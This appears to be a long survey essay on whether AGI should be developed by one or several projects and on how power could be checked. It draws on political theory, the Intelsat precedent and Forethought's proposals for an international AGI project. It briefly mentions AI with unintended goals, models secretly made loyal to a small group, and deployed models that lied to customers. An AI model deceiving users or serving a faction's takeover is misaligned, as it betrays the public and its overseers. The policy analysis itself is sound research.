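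Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asked what could make a US government project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Her answer included a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs, protected channels for staff who disagree, and pauses that either technical staff or leaders could trigger. She warned that a careless project might damage national security more than leaving development with companies would. These checks would have to work inside an organisation without domestic rivals.

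### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for centralising, either by merging all the Western projects or by closing all but the leader. They compared one project with several on racing, theft and the concentration of power.

A single project would clearly have less reason to race against other Western projects. But regulation could also slow a race between American companies, and competition has some safety benefits because it gives companies reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

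They were less sure about the effect on China. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, and the United States could then slow down later, as in the race model. But a central project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by centralising too or by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

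Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

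Davidson and Hadshar were most worried about the concentration of power. Without competitors, a project has less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else falls further behind. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly made an AI system loyal to a small group. A single project could have rules that required it to share access and limited its political activity, but it could abandon those rules more easily than a company can ignore competition, because a company must respond to competition to survive. They had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

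They concluded that centralising was "probably net bad", but stressed their uncertainty. They had not modelled the trade-off between the different risks, and they put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many others do. They also thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. For example, a central project might only train and test the basic models, while several private companies adapted them and sold access.

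### Fewer projects, fewer gambles

One reader who commented on the post applied Bostrom's urn to AI. Each project that builds AGI draws a ball, and some of the balls are systems that pursue goals nobody intended. If each draw carries an independent 5 percent risk, five projects together carry a risk of about 23 percent. More projects add risk even if nobody is racing, and a race would also make each draw more dangerous. The reader wanted one carefully controlled process that would use the first safe systems for safety research before anyone drew again.

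The case for central control assumes that one bad system can do more damage than several good ones can prevent. One reader accepted this assumption because people are easy to kill and easy to threaten. The opposing view is that one good project might instead save the rest, either by finding a way to make AI safe that others could copy or by producing such clear evidence of danger that everyone changed course. On this view, five projects, two of which had solved the safety problem, would probably be safer than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

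The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors, and later pointed out that customers kept using capable models that plainly lied to them. One author accepted this as a small change in the evidence and had also become more worried about racing. That author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six, so they now disagreed only about whether the last competitor is worth keeping.

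Another argument for a single project was security. If a thief had a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project, dividing the effort among three might reduce the chance to 33 percent for each, but the chance of at least one theft would still be about 70 percent. To match the security of the single project, each of the three would have to limit the thief's chance to about 21 percent. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that one project would probably be more secure, but they cared more about whether several could be secure enough. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects very strongly.

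Other readers pointed out that one project is easier to pause, because fewer people have to agree, and that its staff could stop to investigate a worrying result without a competitor overtaking them. Another objected that powerful owners are a concern only if people stay in control of AI. If losing control is likely, the quality of the first successful project could matter far more than the number of other projects. Much of the dispute depends on how likely people think loss of control is. Someone who thinks it is the main danger has good reason to want few projects, while someone who expects AI to obey its owners has more reason to fear a single owner.

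### When rivals respond

All these plans describe an authority that is already secure, but it would first have to beat its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American attempt to do so could provoke the race it was meant to end. It describes a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. China could not be sure that the United States would use superintelligence only for defence, and might speed up its own work, steal more technology or even attack. The United States might also lose the race it had started, or both countries might lose control of their AI systems because they had neglected safety.

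States that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so each side might expect to win a war. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

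The formula from the race model shows when this objection outweighs the case for merging. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With µ = 1 again, the risk is 67 percent for five American teams and one Chinese team with an enmity of 0.5. If the American teams merge and enmity doubles, the risk falls to 50 percent. But if there were only two American teams, merging them and doubling enmity would raise the risk from 33 to 50 percent. When a plan merges only a few companies, a smaller rise in enmity is therefore enough to make the merger increase the risk.

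How much harm a merger would do also depends on whether China is already racing to superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* argued in 2025 that it was, citing announced Chinese investment worth about $250 billion after adjusting for local prices. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race. A comment on *How did Leopold do*, a forum post that assesses Aschenbrenner's forecasts, likewise found little or no evidence of an all-out Chinese effort, and noted that Beijing had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Chinese companies had become much more competitive, but that is different from a national attempt to win at any cost. If China is not yet racing, an American crash programme could give Beijing a reason to start its own.

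An AGI project that got far enough ahead would have to use its lead without frightening others into attacking. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted its leaders to plan from the beginning to use AGI without violence and to leave adversaries their sovereignty. She thought this might be impossible and that, if so, the project should put diplomacy ahead of winning. Even with a good plan, the leaders would have to persuade rivals before the project succeeded, and could offer them only a promise that nobody could enforce afterwards.

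## The case that power serves the public only when others can check it

Many people put little trust in a promise that nobody can enforce, whoever makes it. They think the powerful soon stop looking after the public once they no longer need its support or fear its punishment.

### Whose support a ruler needs

The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues turned this view into a formal theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, and expanded it into a book in 2003. Their selectorate theory describes every government by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Where all adults vote, the selectorate is the whole electorate and the coalition may be close to half of it. In a one-party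 state with sham elections, the selectorate may include millions while the coalition is a few generals and officials.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that leaders want to keep their jobs, and use that assumption to explain both good public services and kleptocracy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce the leader's problem to choosing how to spend a fixed budget, whether on programmes that help everyone or on rewards for people with political influence.

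Suppose a country of 100,000 people has a budget of 1 million coins. The leader can spend it on clean water and clinics, which are worth 500 coins to each person, or hand it out in cash to his coalition.

| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for each member | 100,000 | 100 |
| Value of water and clinics to each member | 500 | 500 |
| What the coalition prefers | Cash | Water and clinics |
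| What everyone else gets | Nothing | 500 each |

The coalition prefers cash to public works whenever it has fewer than 2,000 members. A leader with ten supporters therefore hands them 1 million coins and gives up public works worth 50 million to the country. He may be no greedier than a leader with 10,000 supporters, who would lose office for doing the same.

Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk by the theory's authors, argues that every leader has rivals who want the job and pays his coalition just enough to stop it from defecting. That amount depends on how easily he could replace its members. Suppose the ten supporters look two years ahead. A rival offers them the whole budget in the first year, but once in office he will pay as little as the old leader did and pick a new coalition from the selectorate. If the selectorate has 20 people, each supporter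 has an even chance of being picked again, and the leader must pay him about 66,700 a year to keep him loyal. If it has 10,000, the chance is one in a thousand and about 50,000 is enough, so the leader can keep half the budget instead of a third. A dictator may therefore welcome a mass party or a rigged election with millions of voters, because it makes his inner circle easy to replace.

Without a rival, this leader could keep everything. The theory therefore contradicts the necessity claim, since the leader who serves the public has a rival and needs 10,000 supporters. But the leader who bribes ten people also has a rival, so having one is not enough to make a leader serve the public. Assuming a fixed budget also leaves out Olson's point that a secure ruler has a reason to invest, because healthy subjects produce more and pay more tax.

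Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, modelled how leaders respond to the threat of revolution from outside their coalition. A leader can try to satisfy the public with more public goods, or suppress the ones that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. A ruler who taxes busy cities loses revenue when he shuts down their newspapers and meetings, while one who sells oil may lose very little.

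Critics of the theory can also point out that people can take control of a check on power. The winning coalition can consist of blocs, as the talk mentions. Suppose ten local bosses each control 1,000 of the 10,000 votes. The leader can pay each boss 100,000 coins, and the voters get nothing unless the bosses share. Every voter still has the same legal power as before. Defenders of the theory can answer that the real coalition has only ten members. But if they identify the coalition by who gets paid, they can explain away any corrupt democracy, much as Yarvin could explain away any tyrant.

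Even honest checks mainly protect the people who hold them. Leopold treated Belgians far better than Congolese because he needed the support of many Belgians and of no Congolese.

### Power without a counterweight

Foreigners cannot vote out a dominant state's government, so the main restraint on its behaviour abroad may be other states. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was a leading proponent of structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power among states shapes their behaviour because no authority stands above them. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that a country's internal impulses, liberal or not, drive its policy when no other state can balance its power. The Soviet threat had kept American policy steady for almost half a century, but without a threat, he wrote, a country's policy becomes "sporadic and self-willed".

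Waltz accepted that a dominant state might behave with moderation, but thought that weaker states would still worry about what it would do next and arm or form alliances against it. He also expected a dominant state to exhaust itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. For both reasons, he considered unipolarity the least durable international arrangement. He thought great powers tend towards inattention when there are several, overreaction when there are two, and overextension when there is only one.

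Some of Waltz's evidence came from Central America, where the United States had long been far more powerful than its neighbours. After mining Nicaraguan waters in the 1980s, it refused to let the International Court of Justice judge the matter, although it had earlier recognised the court's authority. When it invaded Panama, it flouted the charter of the Organization of American States, which it had helped to create. The Soviet Union still existed at the time, so these cases support Waltz only if power is compared within the region. Elections, courts and a free press in the United States did not prevent either action.

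The obvious danger of relying on rivals is war. Waltz's own article gives the example of the First World War, which he described as in an important sense "a preventive war all around". Germany feared Russia's growing industry and population, France and Britain feared Germany's, and Britain also worried about the German navy. Each government was looking far ahead, and the future it expected made war seem safer than waiting.

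Waltz also described how a dominant state can keep the peace among others. He cited Robert Art's view that European states would start competing for security again if American troops left, and quoted a European diplomat who could accept American leadership but not another European country's. If that is right, a more even balance of power would have made Europe less safe. Waltz was more optimistic about rivals with nuclear weapons, which he thought make their owners cautious. That caution depends on each side being able to retaliate, but in Bostrom's example a disarming first strike leaves the other side unable to do so.

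### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave a reason for checks on power that does not depend on predicting how rulers will behave. His *Republicanism* (1997) describes freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere at will in a person's choices. A slave whose kind master never gives him orders suffers no interference, but he is still unfree because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. The slave has to watch the master's moods and try to please him.

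Interference can also occur without domination. A law against drunk driving restricts people, but in Pettit's view it does not dominate them if they can contest it and force the government to take their interests into account. A rival to the government does not give people this protection. Two masters who fight over a slave do not free him, even if each treats him better in the hope of winning his loyalty. Non-domination therefore requires checks that the people affected can use, and an authority can meet this requirement even if no rival could defeat it.

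*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection to benevolent rule by AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people, though he stressed his uncertainty. The essay compares such systems to parents who reward and punish their children, and argues that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to the virtue or brilliance of every president.

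Non-domination is hard to achieve completely. The judges, ministers and generals who check one another could also join forces, so everyone remains to some extent at their mercy. A constitution can only make such a conspiracy difficult. If one person in a million could destroy a city, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, everyone would also live at the mercy of thousands of strangers. Pettit accepted that private people can dominate others and that a state has to protect against this, so his view can justify a very strong authority as long as the public can check it.

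*All Watched Over* warns that governments have often used threats, including real ones, to justify taking away freedom. There were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. The essay argues that neither threat was worth the loss of liberty. But neither involved a weapon that a handful of people could use to destroy civilisation, so the lesson may not apply to a threat that does.

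### A tyranny with no outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government could become the most durable tyranny of all. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he examined why totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of life, lasted such a short time in the twentieth century. He argued that these systems changed because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems worked badly. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved, and both ruled until they died.

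Caplan thought the main reason for this change of heart was the existence of freer countries, where people were visibly richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off the outside world, as North Korea did. But then it could not borrow foreign ideas, and its neighbours would eventually overtake and perhaps overthrow it.

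A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The Cato Institute adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". According to Caplan, competition for people and capital is one pressure on governments to treat their citizens well, and that competition would also disappear.

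Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. These figures imply that he gave the world at most about a one-in-five chance of ending up with a single government. He acknowledged that they are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributed to having no other countries left.

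Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, nobody would be left outside it to provide a safety valve. He also thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subjugate the rest. Forethought's scenario of a single dominant AI project depends on his being wrong about that.

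The history Caplan cites is less favourable to rivals in general. Stalin had powerful foreign enemies and killed millions of his own people anyway, and the example of richer countries took decades to have an effect. Caplan also discussed the three warring tyrannies of George Orwell's *1984*, which "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn" because each needs an enemy to keep up its people's fervour. His argument depends on at least one neighbour where people live better, because if every rival is a tyranny, officials have nothing better to compare their own country with.

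*Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (Hughes, 2008) objected to people who saw mainly the risks of government, because a world without a central authority has its own dangers. Caplan also recognised that preventing totalitarianism might conflict with preventing other catastrophes. Someone who thinks a divided world will probably destroy itself could accept his 25 percent estimate and still prefer a single government, unless they also share his suspicion that an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

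### Spreading the technology

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to keep power divided by changing which technologies people build and who has access to them. In *Balance of power*, an essay from December 2025, he wrote that a government should be like a game, not a player. A game's rules and referee let the players pursue their own ends, while a government that acts as a player uses its powers to win. Buterin granted that conflict with outsiders can push a government into acting as a player. That concession comes close to the claim that only an uncontested authority serves the public, because it makes foreign rivals a cause of bad government. But his remedy leaves the rivals in place and tries to make them less dangerous to one another.

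He worried that economies of scale, the advantages of being large, now outpace diffusion, the spread of technology to everyone else. Suppose one company is twice the size of another. If both grow by 10 percent a year, it stays twice as large. But suppose growth rates rise in proportion to size, with the smaller company starting at 10 percent a year and the larger at 20. After five years, the larger one will be more than four and a half times the size of the smaller. Now suppose the smaller company can also copy enough each year to close a fifth of the gap. The lead shrinks to about one and a half times by the fifth year, then widens again because growth keeps accelerating while the rate of copying stays the same.

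Buterin therefore wanted governments to mandate diffusion. They might require companies to make their products work with those of competitors, or to let employees take what they know to another firm. He also wanted people to build technology that helps defenders more than attackers. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) had already argued that some technologies reduce the harm done by other technologies, and that the pursuit of profit would not automatically favor them. A vaccine, for example, protects people from a disease without giving anyone power over them.

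This programme appeals to people who fear a single owner more than misuse. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin asked people who would trust their own government with supreme power to imagine giving it to a randomly chosen major government instead. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the writer and technologist Naam (2026) called concentration of power the greatest risk and argued that the defenders of critical infrastructure need broad access to AI.

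By late 2026 the dispute had turned to what safety-minded AI companies should do. The blogger Scott Alexander preferred a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but he had defended a fallback he called Plan C, in which such companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and use the lead to make it safe. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Plan C is in practice the same as openly seeking dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys race to get there first. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin warned that several companies might follow the same plan, see each other as a danger, and end up in an arms race. He also doubted that national schemes to share the wealth from AI would give foreigners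 any enforceable claim. Selectorate theory would predict the same, because the leaders who run such schemes do not need foreigners' support.

The main objection to diffusion is that it also arms reckless people. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, shares the worry that once superintelligence arrives, people will keep their freedoms only if whoever controls it lets them. He sketches a gradual way to spread AI to keep power balanced, but thinks this would make catastrophes from competition more likely, and prefers to pause frontier development. In December 2026, after the US government and leading technology companies had called for a rapid switch to new forms of encryption, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that some of AI's unexpected new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead gives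 defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. Defensive technology would reduce the need for that time only if it arrived before the weapons.

Buterin conceded in the 2024 interview that a balance among many superintelligent AIs could be "very unstable". One discovery that multiplied computing power a hundredfold might let its owner find all the other improvements before anyone else could catch up. In that case, the technology would have to spread before the discovery, since afterwards the owner could refuse to share.

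Mandating diffusion also requires an authority that can make the largest AI companies obey. A government with that much power could take their technology for itself, so its citizens would need checks strong enough to stop it. Since no government can order an equally powerful one to share, diffusion between rival states would depend on an agreement that each had reason to keep.

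## The case for shared authority bound by rules

Agreements between states often break down when one state grows strong enough to ignore them. Some scholars nevertheless think that a powerful state can tie itself to rules it cannot easily drop, and that whether it does so matters more to everyone else than whether it has rivals.

### Why a victor might limit itself

In *After Victory*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2000) studied what leading states do after winning major wars. A victor can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into an order they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry argued that it can do this by joining institutions that limit how and when it uses its power. In return, the others accept rules that suit the victor and will outlast its advantage.

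Suppose relations between states yield 100 units a year if the victor dominates, and 120 under agreed rules because nobody spends anything on resistance. A dominant victor takes 70 a year while it is ahead, but only 30 once the others have caught up. An even split under the rules would give it 60 throughout. The victor would give up 10 a year now to gain 30 a year later, while the others would gain 30 now and give up 10 later. If the two periods are equally long, both sides gain overall. But a victor that expected to stay ahead forever would refuse, because it would get 70 a year by dominating and only 60 under the rules.

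Each side will also be tempted to leave when it is stronger. Ikenberry thought institutions become harder to leave as routines and commitments build up around them, especially between democracies, whose open politics lets allies anticipate decisions and argue about them. He compared such institutions to a constitution, because both "limit the returns to power". Under a constitution, a party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner cannot take everything.

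He tested the argument on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. In 1815 a proposed security guarantee failed, in his view mainly because the states involved were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. He blamed the failure of 1919 largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. He considered the 1945 settlement the clearest success. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States helped create the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO.

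That success is hard to interpret because the United States had a Soviet rival for most of the period. Ikenberry recognised this and gave particular weight to the survival of these institutions after the Cold War. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions such as NATO bind their strongest member. The American refusal to face the International Court of Justice over Nicaragua supports his view.

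### Restraint without a leader

The political theorist Daniel Deudney, who has written with Ikenberry, argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are in danger both under anarchy, where nothing restrains anyone, and under hierarchy, where nothing restrains the ruler. He called an order in which the members restrain one another "negarchy". His main example was the early United States, where the states formed a union but divided its powers and kept their own militias. He thought that as weapons grow more destructive, people need such restraint over larger areas, and that nuclear weapons had made it necessary for the whole world. Bostrom used a similar premise to argue for global governance strong enough to overrule any state, but Deudney wanted states to control one another's weapons without creating a new ruler.

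Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war over AI. Whether the United States and China would hold back depends on how much each values winning. Suppose a state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 6 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. It does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in three. Inspections that make each side more confident of the other's restraint could therefore prevent a race.

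But if racing alone is worth 12, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors. Supporters of restraint think the lower figure is more realistic, because a state that tried to win might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or give a few of its own people unchecked power.

### How the United States shared its satellites

Communications satellites are an example of a leading state sharing a technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States had the money and technology in the early 1960s to build a global system alone. In 1964 it instead joined European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in founding Intelsat, a consortium to own and manage the satellites. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing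 countries, and imposing a system on others would have undermined both aims.

Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Its share would shrink as others joined, but could never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed the support of at least one European member. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as budgets or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which let the United States outvote Europe with those three countries' support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

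These terms were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. The United States wanted to delay the renegotiation as long as possible, but it cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

The talks opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT, a company the US government had set up, handed management over to Intelsat itself after a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim terms had not allowed.

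The United States kept a promise that ended its majority in Intelsat, which is some of the best evidence that rules can restrain a leader. But it still needed other countries to build or host ground stations, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. Competition with the Soviet Union also gave it a reason to seek goodwill. When the Cold War ended, it cared less about using satellites to win that goodwill, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

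Intelsat also shows that rules and competition can work together. When competitors forced it to lower its prices in developed countries, its rule against price discrimination meant that developing countries paid less too.

### A coalition to build AGI

In January 2026 Forethought considered how to design an AGI project that might become a world government. It judged the following features more desirable in that scenario than they would otherwise be.

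| Feature | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Governments lead the project | Company boards have never had to govern political power, and a chief executive with a loyal AGI could become a dictator |
| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it |
| The members are democracies | The United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy |
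| The arrangement is temporary | People will understand the problem better later, and will have AI to help them |
| Votes are weighted and fixed | Small countries do not get outsized power, and no country can gain votes by expanding its population |
| Outsiders share the benefits | They have less reason to steal the technology, neglect safety to catch up, or attack |

Forethought also pointed to a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. The argument for fixing each country's number of votes is that AGI might allow a country to create digital citizens very quickly, and if each had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. Forethought admitted that fixed votes could eventually become very unfair if real populations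 changed.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns these principles into a detailed plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be for countries that obeyed the rules on training AI and did not attack members, whether or not they joined. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

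The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its values, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would then need about 15 percentage points of the vote from other members and the support of five of the other eight founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving others influence over only a few decisions should secure most of the benefits of an international project without slowing it down too much.

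The requirement for founders' agreement could prove essential. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two thirds. The draft treaty that accompanies the plan requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States could then make even major decisions alone.

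The treaty would also require permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States agreed to renegotiate Intelsat when it expected its lead to shrink, but an intelligence explosion could make its lead in AI grow. Forethought recognised that this might make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control. Five years after AGI could also be too late for the other members to insist on anything.

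Belfield proposed an allied public-private partnership that would give allies less formal power than Forethought's plan. He thought voting rules would risk deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so the United States would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could object, or leave if they were unhappy enough. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security services, whereas Forethought's plan would put half of them in other founding countries. Belfield's version would be easier for an American government to accept, but allies would have influence only as long as the project needed their chips, money and researchers.

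Both plans might reassure outsiders more than a purely American project would. Belfield argued that a president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to cooperate.

Forethought's plan had only tentative support from its author, who worried that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. The author later became more hesitant, partly because a dramatic intelligence explosion now seemed less likely. Forethought does not currently intend to develop the proposals further.

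### What would make an all-powerful project keep its promises?

Forethought's work on Intelsat left open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined the closely related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a penalty that seems large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. Another is that leaders get replaced, and those who stay may be changed by power.

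Sacrifices meant to show good faith do little to solve this. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to a government that means to keep its promise, and 150 to an aggressive one that also hopes to dominate its rivals later. Both would make a sacrifice of 40, so rivals could not use it to tell them apart. Only the aggressive government would make a sacrifice of 60.

A deposit that the government loses only if it breaks its promise works better in theory. If domination is worth 100, a deposit worth more than 100 removes the temptation. Patell and Guest suggested that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But AI might raise the value of domination to 1,000, and a government powerful enough to attack its rivals might also take back the chips, though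 having to do both at once would at least make the attack harder.

Another possible safeguard is to divide control of what the project needs. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the machines for making them come from the Netherlands. These countries can refuse to sell more, but that stops working once the project has enough chips or can make its own. A coalition also weakens this check from outside, since Forethought noted that a group including the whole supply chain would have fewer adversaries able to threaten it. The danger of a takeover by one member would fall, but the coalition would be harder for anyone else to resist.

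Forethought's plan would also split a model's encrypted weights among the founders, possibly with Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key that decrypts the weights is the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each founder knows one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point is consistent with every possible key. More complicated curves can require more founders to cooperate. If any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights, four could block access by refusing.

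This protects weights in storage, but a project has to assemble them to run the model, and anyone who controlled the computers then might be able to copy them. The plan would therefore give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The author doubted that the United States would accept this, and suggested that each founder instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would leave the American chips running after everyone else had destroyed theirs.

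Belfield describes a related veto over training new models, in which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Like the shutdown switches, this veto could keep working after the project gained a decisive advantage, until the project built computers without the restriction.

Inspectors could warn the other members of a violation, but could not stop it themselves. They would have to establish that the known AI systems were safe for other countries and that no secret ones existed. Patell and Guest thought this would be extremely difficult, partly because the project would want to keep its methods secret. Once the project had a decisive advantage, the other members would be unable to stop violations even if inspectors detected every one.

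An AI that refused to help its owners dominate others could remain a safeguard even after outsiders had lost all their power. Forethought's treaty would let members set constraints on the AI's values, such as preventing loyalty to one person or country. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and someone with access to the weights might remove the restriction. The AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the restriction. Patell and Guest warned that making values so hard to change could also preserve mistakes or malicious rules. Even if the AI kept refusing, the project might invent weapons that it could use without the AI's help.

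They concluded that it would be hard to make a promise of restraint credible if everyone knew that the United States would gain overwhelming power, though several policies combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. The promise would be easier to believe if adversaries doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, or if they expected it to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to last until they caught up.

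Another answer is to stop anyone from gaining such an advantage. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Governments would still have to keep their promises for years, but others could respond to a violation while they had the power to do so.

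## Do threats make rulers behave better or worse? Evidence from within states

Plans to restrain an all-powerful AI project have no track record, but rulers have faced stronger and weaker threats from within their own countries for centuries. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, modelled how such threats affect rulers' behaviour, and used the model to explain why some nineteenth-century governments welcomed railways and factories while others kept them out. Robinson had already argued that a ruler might refuse a free road because it would help his opponents organise. In the 2002 model, rulers who have some advantage over their challengers but can still be removed behave worse than both rulers with no advantage and rulers whom nobody can remove.

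### Why a ruler might keep his country poor

In the model, a ruler can adopt an innovation that costs nothing and multiplies output by α. He takes a fixed share of output, so the innovation also multiplies his future income by α if he stays in power. Citizens then decide whether to replace him. Replacing him usually costs the country something, and the cost varies from year to year. Citizens have more reason to replace a ruler who refuses the innovation, because his successor would adopt it.

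Every ruler would innovate if doing so had no effect on his hold on power. But new technology can enrich merchants and manufacturers who want power for themselves, bring discontented workers together in cities, or leave a ruler unsure which regions his army needs to watch. Acemoglu and Robinson call the resulting resistance to change the political replacement effect. Citizens cannot overcome it by promising to compensate the ruler if he falls, because once he has lost power he cannot make them pay.

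The ruler's advantage over challengers after an innovation is µ, which is 0 if he has no advantage and 0.5 or more if nobody can remove him. If he does not innovate, that advantage is γ times as large. His chance of keeping power is ½ + µ if he innovates and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he does not, with any result above 1 meaning certain survival. He blocks the innovation if the second chance is greater than α times the first. When neither outcome is certain, this means that γ is greater than α + 3(α − 1)/(2µ).

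Suppose that the innovation raises output by 10 percent and that γ is 3.

| Advantage µ | Chance of survival if he innovates | That chance times 1.1 | Chance of survival if he blocks | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Innovate |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | Block |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Innovate |

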